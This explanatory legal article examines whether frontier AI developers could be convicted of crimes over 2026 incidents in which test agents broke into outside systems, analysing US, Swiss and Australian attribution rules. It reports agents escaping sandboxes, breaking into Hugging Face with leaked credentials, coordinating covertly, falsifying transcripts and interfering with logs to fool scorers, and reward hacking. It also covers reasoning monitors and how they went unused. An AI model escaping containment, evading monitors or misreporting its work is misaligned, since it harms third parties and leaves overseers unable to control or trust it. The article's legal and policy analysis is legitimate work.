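# Corporate criminal liability as a means of influencing safety practice at frontier AI developers

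## What corporate criminal liability is, and the AI incidents that raised the question

Corporate criminal liability allows a court to convict a company of a crime, not only the people who work for it. The court can fine the company, put it on probation or order it to change how it works. Courts regularly convict companies of offences such as bribery, pollution and manslaughter. The subject became relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, in the summer of 2026. Three of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, each disclosed that AI models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. No human had picked the victims, so it was unclear whether anyone had committed a crime.

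### How a company commits a crime

A serious crime usually requires both an act and a state of mind. In the ordinary hacking offence, the act is accessing a computer without permission, and the state of mind is intending to get in while knowing that permission is missing. Lawyers call the state of mind mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", and distinguish several grades of it. People act with intent when they aim at a result, with knowledge when they are aware of the facts that make the act wrong, and with recklessness when they see a serious risk and take it without good reason. Someone who overlooks a risk that a careful person would have seen is negligent. Negligence is enough for some crimes, including certain kinds of manslaughter, but not for most.

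A company can act and think only through people, so any country that wants to convict companies needs an attribution rule, which is a legal rule for determining whose acts and whose state of mind count as the company's. Legislators and courts have developed roughly three such rules.

| Whose fault is the company's fault? | Where this answer applies |
|---|---|
| Any employee's, if the employee commits the crime within the job and partly for the company's benefit | United States |
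| Senior people's | United Kingdom |
| The organisation's own, because of how it is run | Switzerland, Australia, and the United Kingdom for some offences |

The choice matters most in large companies, where the person who does the damage tends to be far removed from the people in charge. Suppose a junior engineer breaks into a rival's server to help the employer. An American prosecutor can charge the employer based on the engineer's guilt alone, while an English prosecutor generally needs to show that a senior person was party to the crime. Under the third answer, the prosecutor focuses on the company's supervision, culture and precautions rather than on individuals.

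Strict liability offences require no mens rea. The prosecution only has to prove that the prohibited thing happened, as when a shop sells contaminated food. Slabe (2026), a former lawyer and policy adviser, notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public welfare offences and regulatory crimes with modest penalties, and presumes that fault is necessary where the penalty and the stigma are severe. Strict liability differs from the American attribution rule, although under both a company can be guilty when its directors did nothing wrong. The attribution rule still requires that someone at the company had a guilty mind, unless the offence itself is one of strict liability.

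Normally the prosecution must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant does not have to prove anything. Legislators sometimes shift part of this burden of proof to the defendant. When British prosecutors charge a large company with failing to prevent fraud, they must prove the fraud and its link to the company. The company then escapes conviction only if it proves that it had reasonable preventive procedures, though to a lower standard, the balance of probabilities ("more likely than not"). Slabe defends this arrangement by arguing that the company holds the evidence. This argument is especially strong for AI developers, whose test logs, alerts and staff messages are all stored on their own servers.

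### What a conviction adds to damages and fines

A company that causes harm can face a lawsuit or regulatory action long before a prosecutor takes an interest. In a lawsuit, the victim asks a civil court for damages, mainly as compensation. But the victim decides whether to sue, and Hugging Face, which suffered the worst of the 2026 break-ins, did not. It partnered with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe regards as rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry. Outsiders cannot tell whether it also recovered its losses privately.

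A regulator's fine goes to the state and penalises the breach of a particular rule, such as a reporting deadline. The regulator usually has less to prove than a prosecutor would. Fines can be very large, in some regimes a percentage of worldwide turnover, but they can be imposed without a finding that the company committed a crime.

A conviction makes that finding and condemns the company in public, which puts shareholders' money and officers' reputations at risk. It can also bring court-ordered reform. Slabe mentions orders to withdraw a model or hold back a capability, and probation, under which a company must build and maintain a compliance programme (internal rules, training, monitoring and discipline that should prevent and detect offences) under supervision. But civil courts can issue injunctions and many regulators can order changes, so a government that wanted only compensation and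 reform could get much of both without the criminal law. The case for criminal liability therefore depends heavily on condemnation, and on the idea that companies will work harder to avoid it than to avoid paying money.

### What safety practice rests on today

Such a law would try to influence a developer's safety practice, meaning what the company does to prevent harm. The company tests models for dangerous abilities before release, contains them during those tests, monitors what they do, decides whether to release them, and reports what went wrong. For example, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes software that detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

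Most of this safety work is based on frameworks that the companies wrote themselves. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for instance, internal committees review serious risks. Transparency laws in a few US states, including California, require developers to publish such frameworks and report certain incidents. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

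American law has large gaps here. According to Slabe, the lawyers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena reviewed the new state statutes in July and concluded that arguably none of them required anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in. The newsletter Platformer similarly observed that nothing had obliged OpenAI to publish the detailed account it later released. In August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released a letter to Meta that called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties, none of which yet existed for tests of this kind.

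### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, is a collection of exercises in which a model must exploit a software flaw and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. AI agents, which are models that use software tools to work through a task on their own, attempted the exercises in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first disclosure on July 21 that it had left off safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to know the most they could do.

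Many of the exercises may have had no solution. OpenAI's post-mortem of August 26, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that the agents rarely gave up on these tasks and instead looked for ways to cheat. Agents that should have worked alone found a way to leave each other messages in a shared internal service, and they reached the internet through flaws in the same service. There they found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, had accidentally exposed. Using these credentials and some previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, they got into its production systems between July 11 and July 13. According to a longer technical report from OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that serve Hugging Face's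 datasets, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate the agents' behaviour: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents were on the unauthorised message board and about 700 took part in the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and one agent gave the others hundreds of assignments. Their main purpose at Hugging Face seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the hidden strings by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would also check how they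 had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the attack could not have improved any scores.

Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' written reasoning that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined it anyway. In a passage that OpenAI published, one agent described its own actions as "arguably unauthorized". A few declined to take part. If a human hacker had written such notes, they would be close to a confession, and wanting to cheat on a test would be no defence. But an AI agent is not a legal person, an employee or a senior manager. Slabe argues that both the American and the English attribution rules need a human being with a guilty mind, and that no existing offence squarely fits what happened. State attorneys general (2026), who told OpenAI in August to preserve its records, cited consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes.

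### What OpenAI's staff knew

If the agents' state of mind does not count, what matters is the humans' state of mind, and the record in OpenAI's technical report is less favorable to the company than "the AI did it" would suggest. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On June 27 a security alert led responders to agents probing the internal network from an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 responders discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service. They took it offline and fixed the vulnerabilities they knew of, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. The agents were on the internet again the next day. OpenAI noticed nothing further until July 19, three days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in.

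The strength of a criminal case against OpenAI depends on the attribution rule. An American prosecutor could start with the responders who let the test run on, but would have to show that one of them had the state of mind that a hacking offence requires. Poor judgement about a test that still seemed to be an internal matter probably falls short of that. An English prosecutor would look at more senior staff. On OpenAI's account, the leaders in charge of detection and response did not yet know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. Under a rule based on how the company was organised, their ignorance would be no excuse, because a well-run organisation is supposed to make sure that warnings get past junior staff.

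The same goes for precautions that the company had but did not use. Before the incident, OpenAI ran software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI calculates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the settings that ordinary ChatGPT users get. OpenAI had a reason to leave those settings off, because they would have distorted the measurement. That reason does not seem to apply to monitoring, because watching a test does not make the model perform worse. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all tests in which models of this capability use tools.

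Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI itself. Wijk and colleagues focused on July 7 to 13, and the earlier warnings and the company's own investigation were outside their remit. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their text, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Fortune (2026) has since reported that agents posted pages on a German wiki in an earlier episode that OpenAI had apparently not disclosed. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers who found it took as a sign that employees had learned of it and shut the agents down. The outside reviewers therefore studied the agents' actions rather than who knew what and when, which is mostly what a criminal court would want to know.

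### Other victims and other developers

OpenAI then searched about 50 petabytes of its records for similar cases, and by September 26 it had notified more than 100 organisations. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the company sends a notice when a model has bypassed an organisation's security controls without authorisation or affected the availability of its services. A notice does not mean that the model compromised a system or saw private information. Four Australian public bodies were among the recipients. Models had accessed their websites without authorisation in June, but OpenAI's review did not find this until mid-August, and the agencies learned of it in September. In October, Geo News' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* (2026) reported that the Hugging Face break-in was still the most severe case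 OpenAI had found. The notices show that the problem was broad. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI carried on after a warning, which a charge of recklessness would require, because at least some of the events happened before the July break-in.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic dated July 30, reports three incidents in which its Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the test environments. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines had live internet access, although the instructions told the models that they had none. In the most serious case, a model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several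 hundred rows of production data. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had not noticed anything.

Meta's case became public on August 5. One of its models had hacked another company during a security test, and in a statement carried by Shepparton News, Meta attributed the model's internet access to a misconfiguration, again by Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) contrasts the cases at Anthropic and Meta, where the models had internet access by mistake, with the one at OpenAI, where agents exploited an unknown flaw to get out. Legally, a failure to check whether a test machine was online may be harder to excuse than an escape that nobody foresaw, but a contractor's involvement gives the developer someone else to blame.

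Anthropic later withdrew part of its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, because the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. In September it disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. It now diagnosed "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". By recklessness Anthropic means a model's readiness to keep trying at a task even when this could lead to harm, which is not the legal sense of the word. Still, the experiments behind the diagnosis come close to what a court would want to know. When researchers edited the record of one attack to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence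 was unambiguous.

It can be hard to infer guilt from an AI system's logs. In this episode, the developer misread them at first despite having full access to the model. At OpenAI, the logs were also not fully reliable as a record of events. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of them to try to fool the scorer.

The companies published most of this voluntarily. Fear of prosecution might make a developer run its next test more carefully, or it might lead its lawyers to limit what the next post-mortem discloses. The remaining questions are whether a court could convict a company for what its AI agents did at Hugging Face, and whether the threat of conviction would improve the company's safety practice.

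## United States: the company answers for its employees' crimes

The American attribution rule is called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". Courts borrowed it from civil law, where employers have long had to pay for damage their employees do on the job. It makes it easier to convict a company than the rules in most other countries do. If it does not cover what OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the narrower British rule for senior people probably does not either.

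### From the employee's crime to the company's

The Supreme Court approved the rule for crimes in 1909, in New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States. A manager at the railroad had secretly given sugar shippers rebates that brought their price below the published rate. Congress had banned such rebates in a statute that expressly counted an agent's acts as the railroad's own. The railroad objected that its directors had never authorised a crime and that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court answered that companies now handled most of the country's business, and that immunity would remove the only effective way of controlling them. Federal courts have since applied the rule to federal crimes generally. State rules vary, and some states require the involvement of a senior manager for many offences.

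A federal prosecutor has to prove three things. The first is that an employee or other agent committed a crime, with the state of mind it requires. The prosecutor does not have to charge that person, and juries have sometimes convicted a company while acquitting the individuals on trial with it.

Second, the employee must have acted within the scope of the job, which courts interpret broadly. In 1972 the federal appeals court for the western states upheld Hilton's conviction over an agreement among hotels in Portland, Oregon, to favour suppliers who paid into a fund for attracting conventions. The agreement amounted to an illegal boycott of suppliers who did not pay. The manager of the Hilton hotel had told the purchasing agent not to take part, but the agent threatened a supplier with the loss of the hotel's business anyway, and later blamed personal dislike of the supplier's representative.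 The court held Hilton liable because buying supplies was the agent's job, and the company's contrary instructions were no defence. On this view, a compliance programme does not protect a company from conviction, although it can affect whether prosecutors bring charges and how heavy the sentence is.

Third, the employee must have meant to benefit the company, at least in part, but the company does not have to gain anything. In a 1985 case against Automated Medical Laboratories, a manager had taken part in falsifying records at a blood plasma centre to hide violations from federal inspectors. The company argued that he was only looking after his own career. The appeals court upheld the conviction because his career depended on the company staying out of trouble with the inspectors. But in 1962 another appeals court overturned the conviction of Standard Oil of Texas because its employees had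 falsified production records to help an outside oil producer who was bribing them.

### When nobody at the company knew enough

In a large company, each employee may know only some of the facts that make an act criminal. In United States v. Bank of New England (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash in a single visit by presenting several cheques, each for a smaller amount. The bank did not report these withdrawals, as the law required. The trial judge told the jurors to add up what the employees knew, so that if one knew part of the reporting duty and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court in Boston approved, reasoning that companies divide up knowledge when they divide up work and should not escape liability that way. Lawyers call this the collective knowledge doctrine.

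Later courts have been wary of the collective knowledge doctrine. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a verdict against a government contractor, Science Applications International, in a civil fraud case because the jury instructions had allowed jurors to infer guilty knowledge by combining what different people innocently knew, even if those people had never spoken to each other. Other courts have accepted that employees' knowledge of facts can be combined, but not their intent, because several innocent purposes do not add up to a guilty one. Even in Bank of New England, the appeals court relied on the bank's flagrant indifference to its duties to show that the failure was wilful. The doctrine is therefore a shaky basis for prosecuting a serious crime, particularly one that requires intent.

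Wilful blindness is a better established substitute for knowledge. The Supreme Court set out the test in Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB (2011), a patent case in which it drew on criminal law. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. Under the test, the defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Taking a serious risk or carelessly failing to investigate is not enough.

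For a few offences, prosecutors can convict a senior officer personally without proving a guilty mind. In United States v. Dotterweich (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug company's general manager for shipping mislabelled and adulterated drugs, without proof that he knew about them. United States v. Park (1975) involved the chief executive of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had told him they had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse, and when they returned months later there were still rats. He said he had delegated the cleaning to people he trusted, but the Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and did not. He was fined $250. Under this responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can still argue that preventing the violation was impossible.

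### The hacking statute and the Hugging Face break-in

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its broadest offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The physical part of this offence is easy to find in the companies' own accounts. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* identifies stolen credentials, access without permission, and a victim that had to rebuild servers and hire forensic specialists. But it concludes that OpenAI has a very good defence, because nobody told the models to attack Hugging Face. On this view, removing the safeguards was like taking the brakes off a car for a crash test.

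The first question is whether OpenAI "accessed" anything when its agents did, which courts have begun to address in civil cases. Amazon sued Perplexity, whose AI browser shopped on Amazon from customers' accounts after Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory by the American law firm Alston & Bird, reports that a trial court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction and analysed the agent's conduct under ordinary computer-access law. In August, another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), described a decision in the case that was more favourable to AI companies. It may have mattered in that decision whether the user's device or the AI itself contacted Amazon's servers. That distinction seems to help OpenAI less than Perplexity, because OpenAI's agents were working in OpenAI's own test with no outside user involved.

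Intent is the larger problem. OpenAI's staff ran the hacking tests as part of their jobs and for the company's benefit, so a prosecutor would have little trouble with the second and third steps of respondeat superior. But the first step requires an employee who committed the crime, and no employee is known to have intended the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems, or to have known at the time that they were inside. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the Justice Department's manual for prosecutors, which says they must be ready to show that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. The manual does not bind judges, but a prosecutor who could not meet this standard would struggle to get the case approved.

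In *AI Gone Rogue*, the lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that a prosecutor could rely on recklessness instead. They point to a provision about a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". In their view, running a very capable hacking model with its safeguards off and an indirect link to the internet could count as disregarding a known risk. But "recklessly" applies only to the damage. The access must still be intentional, so the theory faces the same obstacle.

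Cohen and colleagues also cite Robert Morris, a graduate student who in 1988 released a self-copying program that spread through university, government and military computers and disabled many of them. Morris had not meant to cause damage, but in 1991 an appeals court held that intending the access was enough. A programmer can therefore be guilty of break-ins that a program carries out without step-by-step human direction, on machines the programmer never picked. But Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI gave its agents targets inside a sandbox and tried to keep the agents there. A federal statute on accomplices also allows a prosecutor to treat someone who wilfully causes a criminal act as having committed it, which would cover an engineer who deliberately used an agent to hack a rival. No one has shown that OpenAI's engineers did this.

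Collective knowledge, which combines what different employees knew, would make the company look worse but would not close this gap. Different staff saw the warning signs of May, June and July, and the test's designers knew that the safeguards were off. Collectively, the company knew that agents built for hacking kept getting out of their test environment. But no employee knew during the attack that agents were inside Hugging Face, so the company did not know it collectively either. What the employees knew together is closer to recklessness than to intent.

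Proving wilful blindness would require evidence that someone suspected agents were breaking into outside systems and chose not to look. OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitor on these tests, but nothing published so far indicates that it left the monitor off to avoid finding out. An internal message advising colleagues not to check the logs would make the case for wilful blindness much stronger. Alston & Bird makes a similar point about companies that deliberately avoid asking how their agents get results.

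The responsible corporate officer doctrine would fit the facts best, because OpenAI's executives had the authority to stop the tests or have them monitored. But it applies only where Congress has created an offence that requires no guilty mind, as it did for food and drugs. The hacking statute requires intent, and Congress has not passed a law for AI testing comparable to the one for food and drugs.

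### Is the next break-in a knowing one?

In July, Alston & Bird described three scenarios: a user tells an agent to hack, a user gives it vague instructions that foreseeably lead to hacking, or the agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator anticipated. They considered criminal intent hardest to prove in the third scenario, assuming there had been no similar incidents before. They said that ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or repeated signs of unauthorised behaviour could change the analysis. Four weeks later, OpenAI published a technical report that described examples of each. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that models had sometimes received rewards in training after exploiting flaws in their environment, which OpenAI thinks may have reinforced the habit. In one case, a model was rewarded for success after copying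 the answer from a program that it was supposed to recreate.

Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, takes this argument furthest. He told Johnson that only the first company to have such an incident could claim that it did not know its agents would do this. He thinks that after the second, third or fourth, another incident is at least "knowing".

Leonard Bailey disagrees about the statute. He used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, and helped develop its policy against prosecuting good-faith security researchers. He would not consider a charge under the current hacking law, and he doubts that amending it would help much, because such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies.

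At a Senate hearing on September 30, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm said that the published reports would read like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But he also warned that the hacking laws' intent requirement, which was written for humans, could limit their use, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He would rather use consumer protection and negligence law now. He also asked Congress for strict liability, which according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026) would apply to agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

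Ohm's substitution is a useful test of the rule. If the agents had been employees, their written reasoning would be strong evidence of a crime, and under the Hilton case OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that they had disobeyed instructions. It would be less clear whether they acted for OpenAI's benefit. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the senators that the agents spent days hiding their cheating, partly by trying to interfere with logs. OpenAI's lawyers could compare them with the employees at Standard Oil of Texas, who worked against their employer, while a prosecutor could compare them with the manager at the plasma centre, who hid violations partly to get ahead. The argument is hypothetical for now, because current law does not let a court treat an AI's acts as an employee's, though some reformers want to change that.

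Kajunju's argument seems to merge knowing that a result will follow with being aware that it might. A person generally knows that a result will follow when practically certain of it. A developer that repairs its sandbox and runs another test is aware that agents might get out, but expects them to stay in. That awareness makes the developer reckless if it has no good reason for taking the risk, but it does not make the next break-in intentional, which the hacking statute requires. Congress raised the standard for the main offence from "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 so that the law would focus on people who clearly meant to get in.

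Anthropic and OpenAI discovered several of their incidents only when they later searched old records, so those incidents could not have put anyone on notice before then. Since the summer, however, no frontier AI developer can plausibly claim that it did not know its agents might hack outsiders.

Kajunju would still be right in some cases. If staff saw agents inside another company's network and let the test continue because the results were interesting, they would know the facts that make the access unauthorised and would be choosing to let it go on. A prosecutor could make nearly as strong a case if staff restarted a test without closing a security hole they knew about. OpenAI did restart its tests two days after agents had taken over the shared service, but only after fixing the flaws it knew about. Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face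 incident*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley called it reckless to continue testing after detecting the behaviour, which may well be fair but is not an accusation of hacking.

Repeated warnings matter much more when somebody dies, because some killings are crimes even without intent to kill. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, discusses the Californian case of Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents, and Knoller had ignored advice to muzzle them. A jury convicted her of murder, and the California Supreme Court held that awareness of endangering life was enough to establish the malice that murder requires. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's systems and patients died, a prosecutor could similarly argue that the developer's staff had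 known about earlier break-ins and carried on.

Even then, companies often avoid conviction. An Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide after three people died in a crash in which a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the backup driver instead. The backup driver's closest equivalent at an AI developer might be the on-call responder who decided that a test did not need to stop.

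### Lies about safety are easier to prosecute

The same rule works much better against dishonesty. Suppose a developer is preparing to sell shares, and an employee writes in the prospectus that the company monitors all its hacking tests, knowing this is false. The employee has probably committed securities fraud, did so while doing the job, and meant to help the company raise money, which completes all three steps. Under the Hilton rule, an internal policy requiring honesty would be no defence. The engineers who left the tests unmonitored may have created much more danger without committing any crime.

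| What the staff do | Likely federal offence | State of mind that the prosecutor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Run a hacking test from which agents escape | Computer hacking | Intent to access the victim's computer, and awareness of the facts that made this unauthorised |
| Mislead investors about how the company tests its models | Securities fraud or wire fraud | Knowledge that the statement was false, and intent to deceive |
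| Give a federal agency a false answer about an incident | False statements | Knowledge that the answer was false and that lying was unlawful |
| Delete logs to hamper a federal investigation | Obstruction of justice | Intent to obstruct the investigation |

A developer's staff have many opportunities to commit such offences. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI was heading for a public share offering when the break-in occurred. Senator Hawley sent the company 16 questions and gave it until October 1 to answer. The federal offence of false statements covers formal investigations by congressional committees, but whether it covers a single senator's letter depends on the authority under which it was sent.

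Prosecutors have used obstruction law against an executive who hid a hack. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers while the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, was investigating an earlier breach. Joseph Sullivan, then Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC and concealing a felony, though he had taken no part in the hack. An executive at an AI developer who hid a break-in by AI agents from an FTC inquiry would risk the obstruction charge. A charge of concealing a felony would be harder to bring, because someone must have committed the felony, and it is doubtful that anyone does when an AI agent hacks on its own.

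Destroying records can also create criminal liability. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). Anyone who deleted records after that would struggle to claim they didn't know about the inquiry. Federal law also punishes destroying records in anticipation of a federal investigation that has not yet begun. Congress added that offence in 2002, after employees of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about Enron.

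These laws do not cover honest mistakes. When Anthropic withdrew its explanation of why Claude had attacked real systems, it admitted that it had been too confident, but overconfidence is not a crime. Courts also tend to dismiss vague statements such as "safety is our priority" because no investor would rely on them. And if a spokesperson sincerely makes a statement that an engineer elsewhere in the company knows is false, the prosecutor must again argue for collective knowledge.

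In practice, current law therefore covers a company's statements about its safety practice far better than the practice itself, so developers have a strong reason not to lie about their tests but only a weak one to run them safely. Companies that publish detailed frameworks and incident reports also face more legal risk than those that publish little, because a detailed statement is easier to prove false.

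### Florida's murder theory

The most advanced criminal inquiry into an AI developer concerns a shooting at Florida State University on April 17, 2025. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced the investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after prosecutors had read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. According to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, anyone in Florida who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it, and ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person. An OpenAI spokeswoman told Fortune (2026) that the company was not responsible for the shooting and had proactively shared information.

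Uthmeier's "if it were a person" makes the same substitution as Ohm and has the same problem. A person who knowingly advised a gunman would have a guilty mind, but Florida has to find one among OpenAI's staff. Its subpoenas suggest that prosecutors understand this. Prosecutors asked for policies and training materials on threats of harm and on reporting crimes to the police, organisation charts from three dates, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT. News From The States reports that the first subpoena was meant to establish who designed and enforced the policies and what people knew.

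Knowing about a crime would probably not be enough to make a company an accomplice. Just Security explains that an accomplice must generally take an active step to further the crime and want it to succeed, and compares two federal prosecutions. Staff at Backpage, a classified advertising site, rewrote prostitution adverts to get them past moderation and coached advertisers to do the same. Two of its officers pleaded guilty and juries convicted three others. FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated warnings from federal agencies and Congress, but gave them the same service as its other customers. The Justice Department dropped the case four days into the trial. The judge had doubted that prosecutors could prove that FedEx intended the drugs to be distributed illegally.

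The guide draws three questions from these cases: how specific the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had shaped its business around them. OpenAI looks like FedEx on the second and third, since it offers the same chatbot to a huge and mostly law-abiding public. Its position is weaker on the first, because a chatbot writes an answer for one person's situation, which is more specific help than carrying a parcel. But software wrote the answers, and prosecutors would still need an employee who knew about the conversations and wanted to help. Unless the subpoenaed records reveal such a person, which seems unlikely, the aiding-and-abetting theory will probably fail.

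Florida also brought a civil case against OpenAI on June 1, according to *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026). *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that in September Uthmeier asked the judge in that case to stop OpenAI temporarily from developing new models until it had additional safety measures. The same month, he announced that he would seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (WFSU News, 2026). This suggests that he may not be confident in the existing law. An attorney general can request an order like the one in the civil case without bringing a criminal case, and if the judge granted it, it would affect OpenAI's development more directly than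 most criminal fines.

### The other inquiries are mostly civil

The remaining state inquiries have mostly used civil powers. A coalition of attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June, before the break-in. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces the Wall Street Journal's list of the topics, which includes advertising, health data, minors and models' tendency to flatter users. Inquiries into hacking came later. On August 24, Alabama's attorney general announced a subpoena about OpenAI's oversight and safeguards. California's attorney general disclosed another on October 1. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes it as part of a broader investigation of cybersecurity risks from the company's models. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reports that Delaware's Department of Justice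 then opened its own investigation, a year after it approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure.

These officials can investigate without first finding an employee with a guilty mind, and civil claims for negligence or unfair business practices do not require intent. California has also passed a law that stops defendants in civil cases from avoiding liability solely because an AI acted autonomously. Alston & Bird notes that the law does not change federal criminal law.

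The FTC has similar civil powers over unfair and deceptive practices, and Ohm recommended using them. The agency sent OpenAI a formal demand for documents in 2023, but the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit noted that the demand focused on the company's advertising and marketing. The FTC has not announced a case over the Hugging Face incident.

Private plaintiffs may get a ruling before prosecutors do. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, sued OpenAI in a California court on September 29 under the state's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an injunction against unauthorised access by OpenAI and its agents, but no damages. OpenAI considers the suit completely without merit. The law is part of California's penal code and allows both prosecutions and civil suits, so a decision on whether OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face through its agents could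 also matter to prosecutors.

An executive order of June 2, 2026, issued before the incident, directed the Justice Department to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI agents. It did not change the elements of the offence. The FBI has known about the break-in since July, but as of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or any of their employees over the agents' break-ins, and Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI over the shooting.

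## Switzerland and Australia: the company answers for how it is organised

American prosecutors can convict a company only if one of its employees committed a crime, and so far nobody at OpenAI seems to have done so. Swiss and Australian law let a prosecutor consider how the company was organised, which is where OpenAI's record is weakest. But a Swiss prosecutor would still face much the same obstacle as an American one, because someone at the company must have committed an offence. An Australian prosecutor might avoid that obstacle by using provisions that courts have hardly ever applied.

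### Two ways to be badly organised

Switzerland has held companies criminally liable since October 2003, under Article 102 of its Criminal Code. The article covers private companies, sole traders and most public bodies, and contains two different rules.

Paragraph 1, as translated in droit-bilingue.ch's *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937), applies to any felony or misdemeanour committed in the course of the company's business. These categories cover everything above petty offences. If the company's poor organisation makes it impossible to attribute the crime to a particular person, the court attributes it to the company. Lawyers call this subsidiary liability because the company is liable only when the crime can't be attributed to an individual.

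Paragraph 2 applies whether or not anyone can identify the individual who committed the offence, but only to a closed list of offences. The list covers criminal and terrorist organisations, terrorist financing, money laundering, and several forms of bribery. The company is guilty if it failed to take all reasonable organisational measures necessary to prevent the offence.

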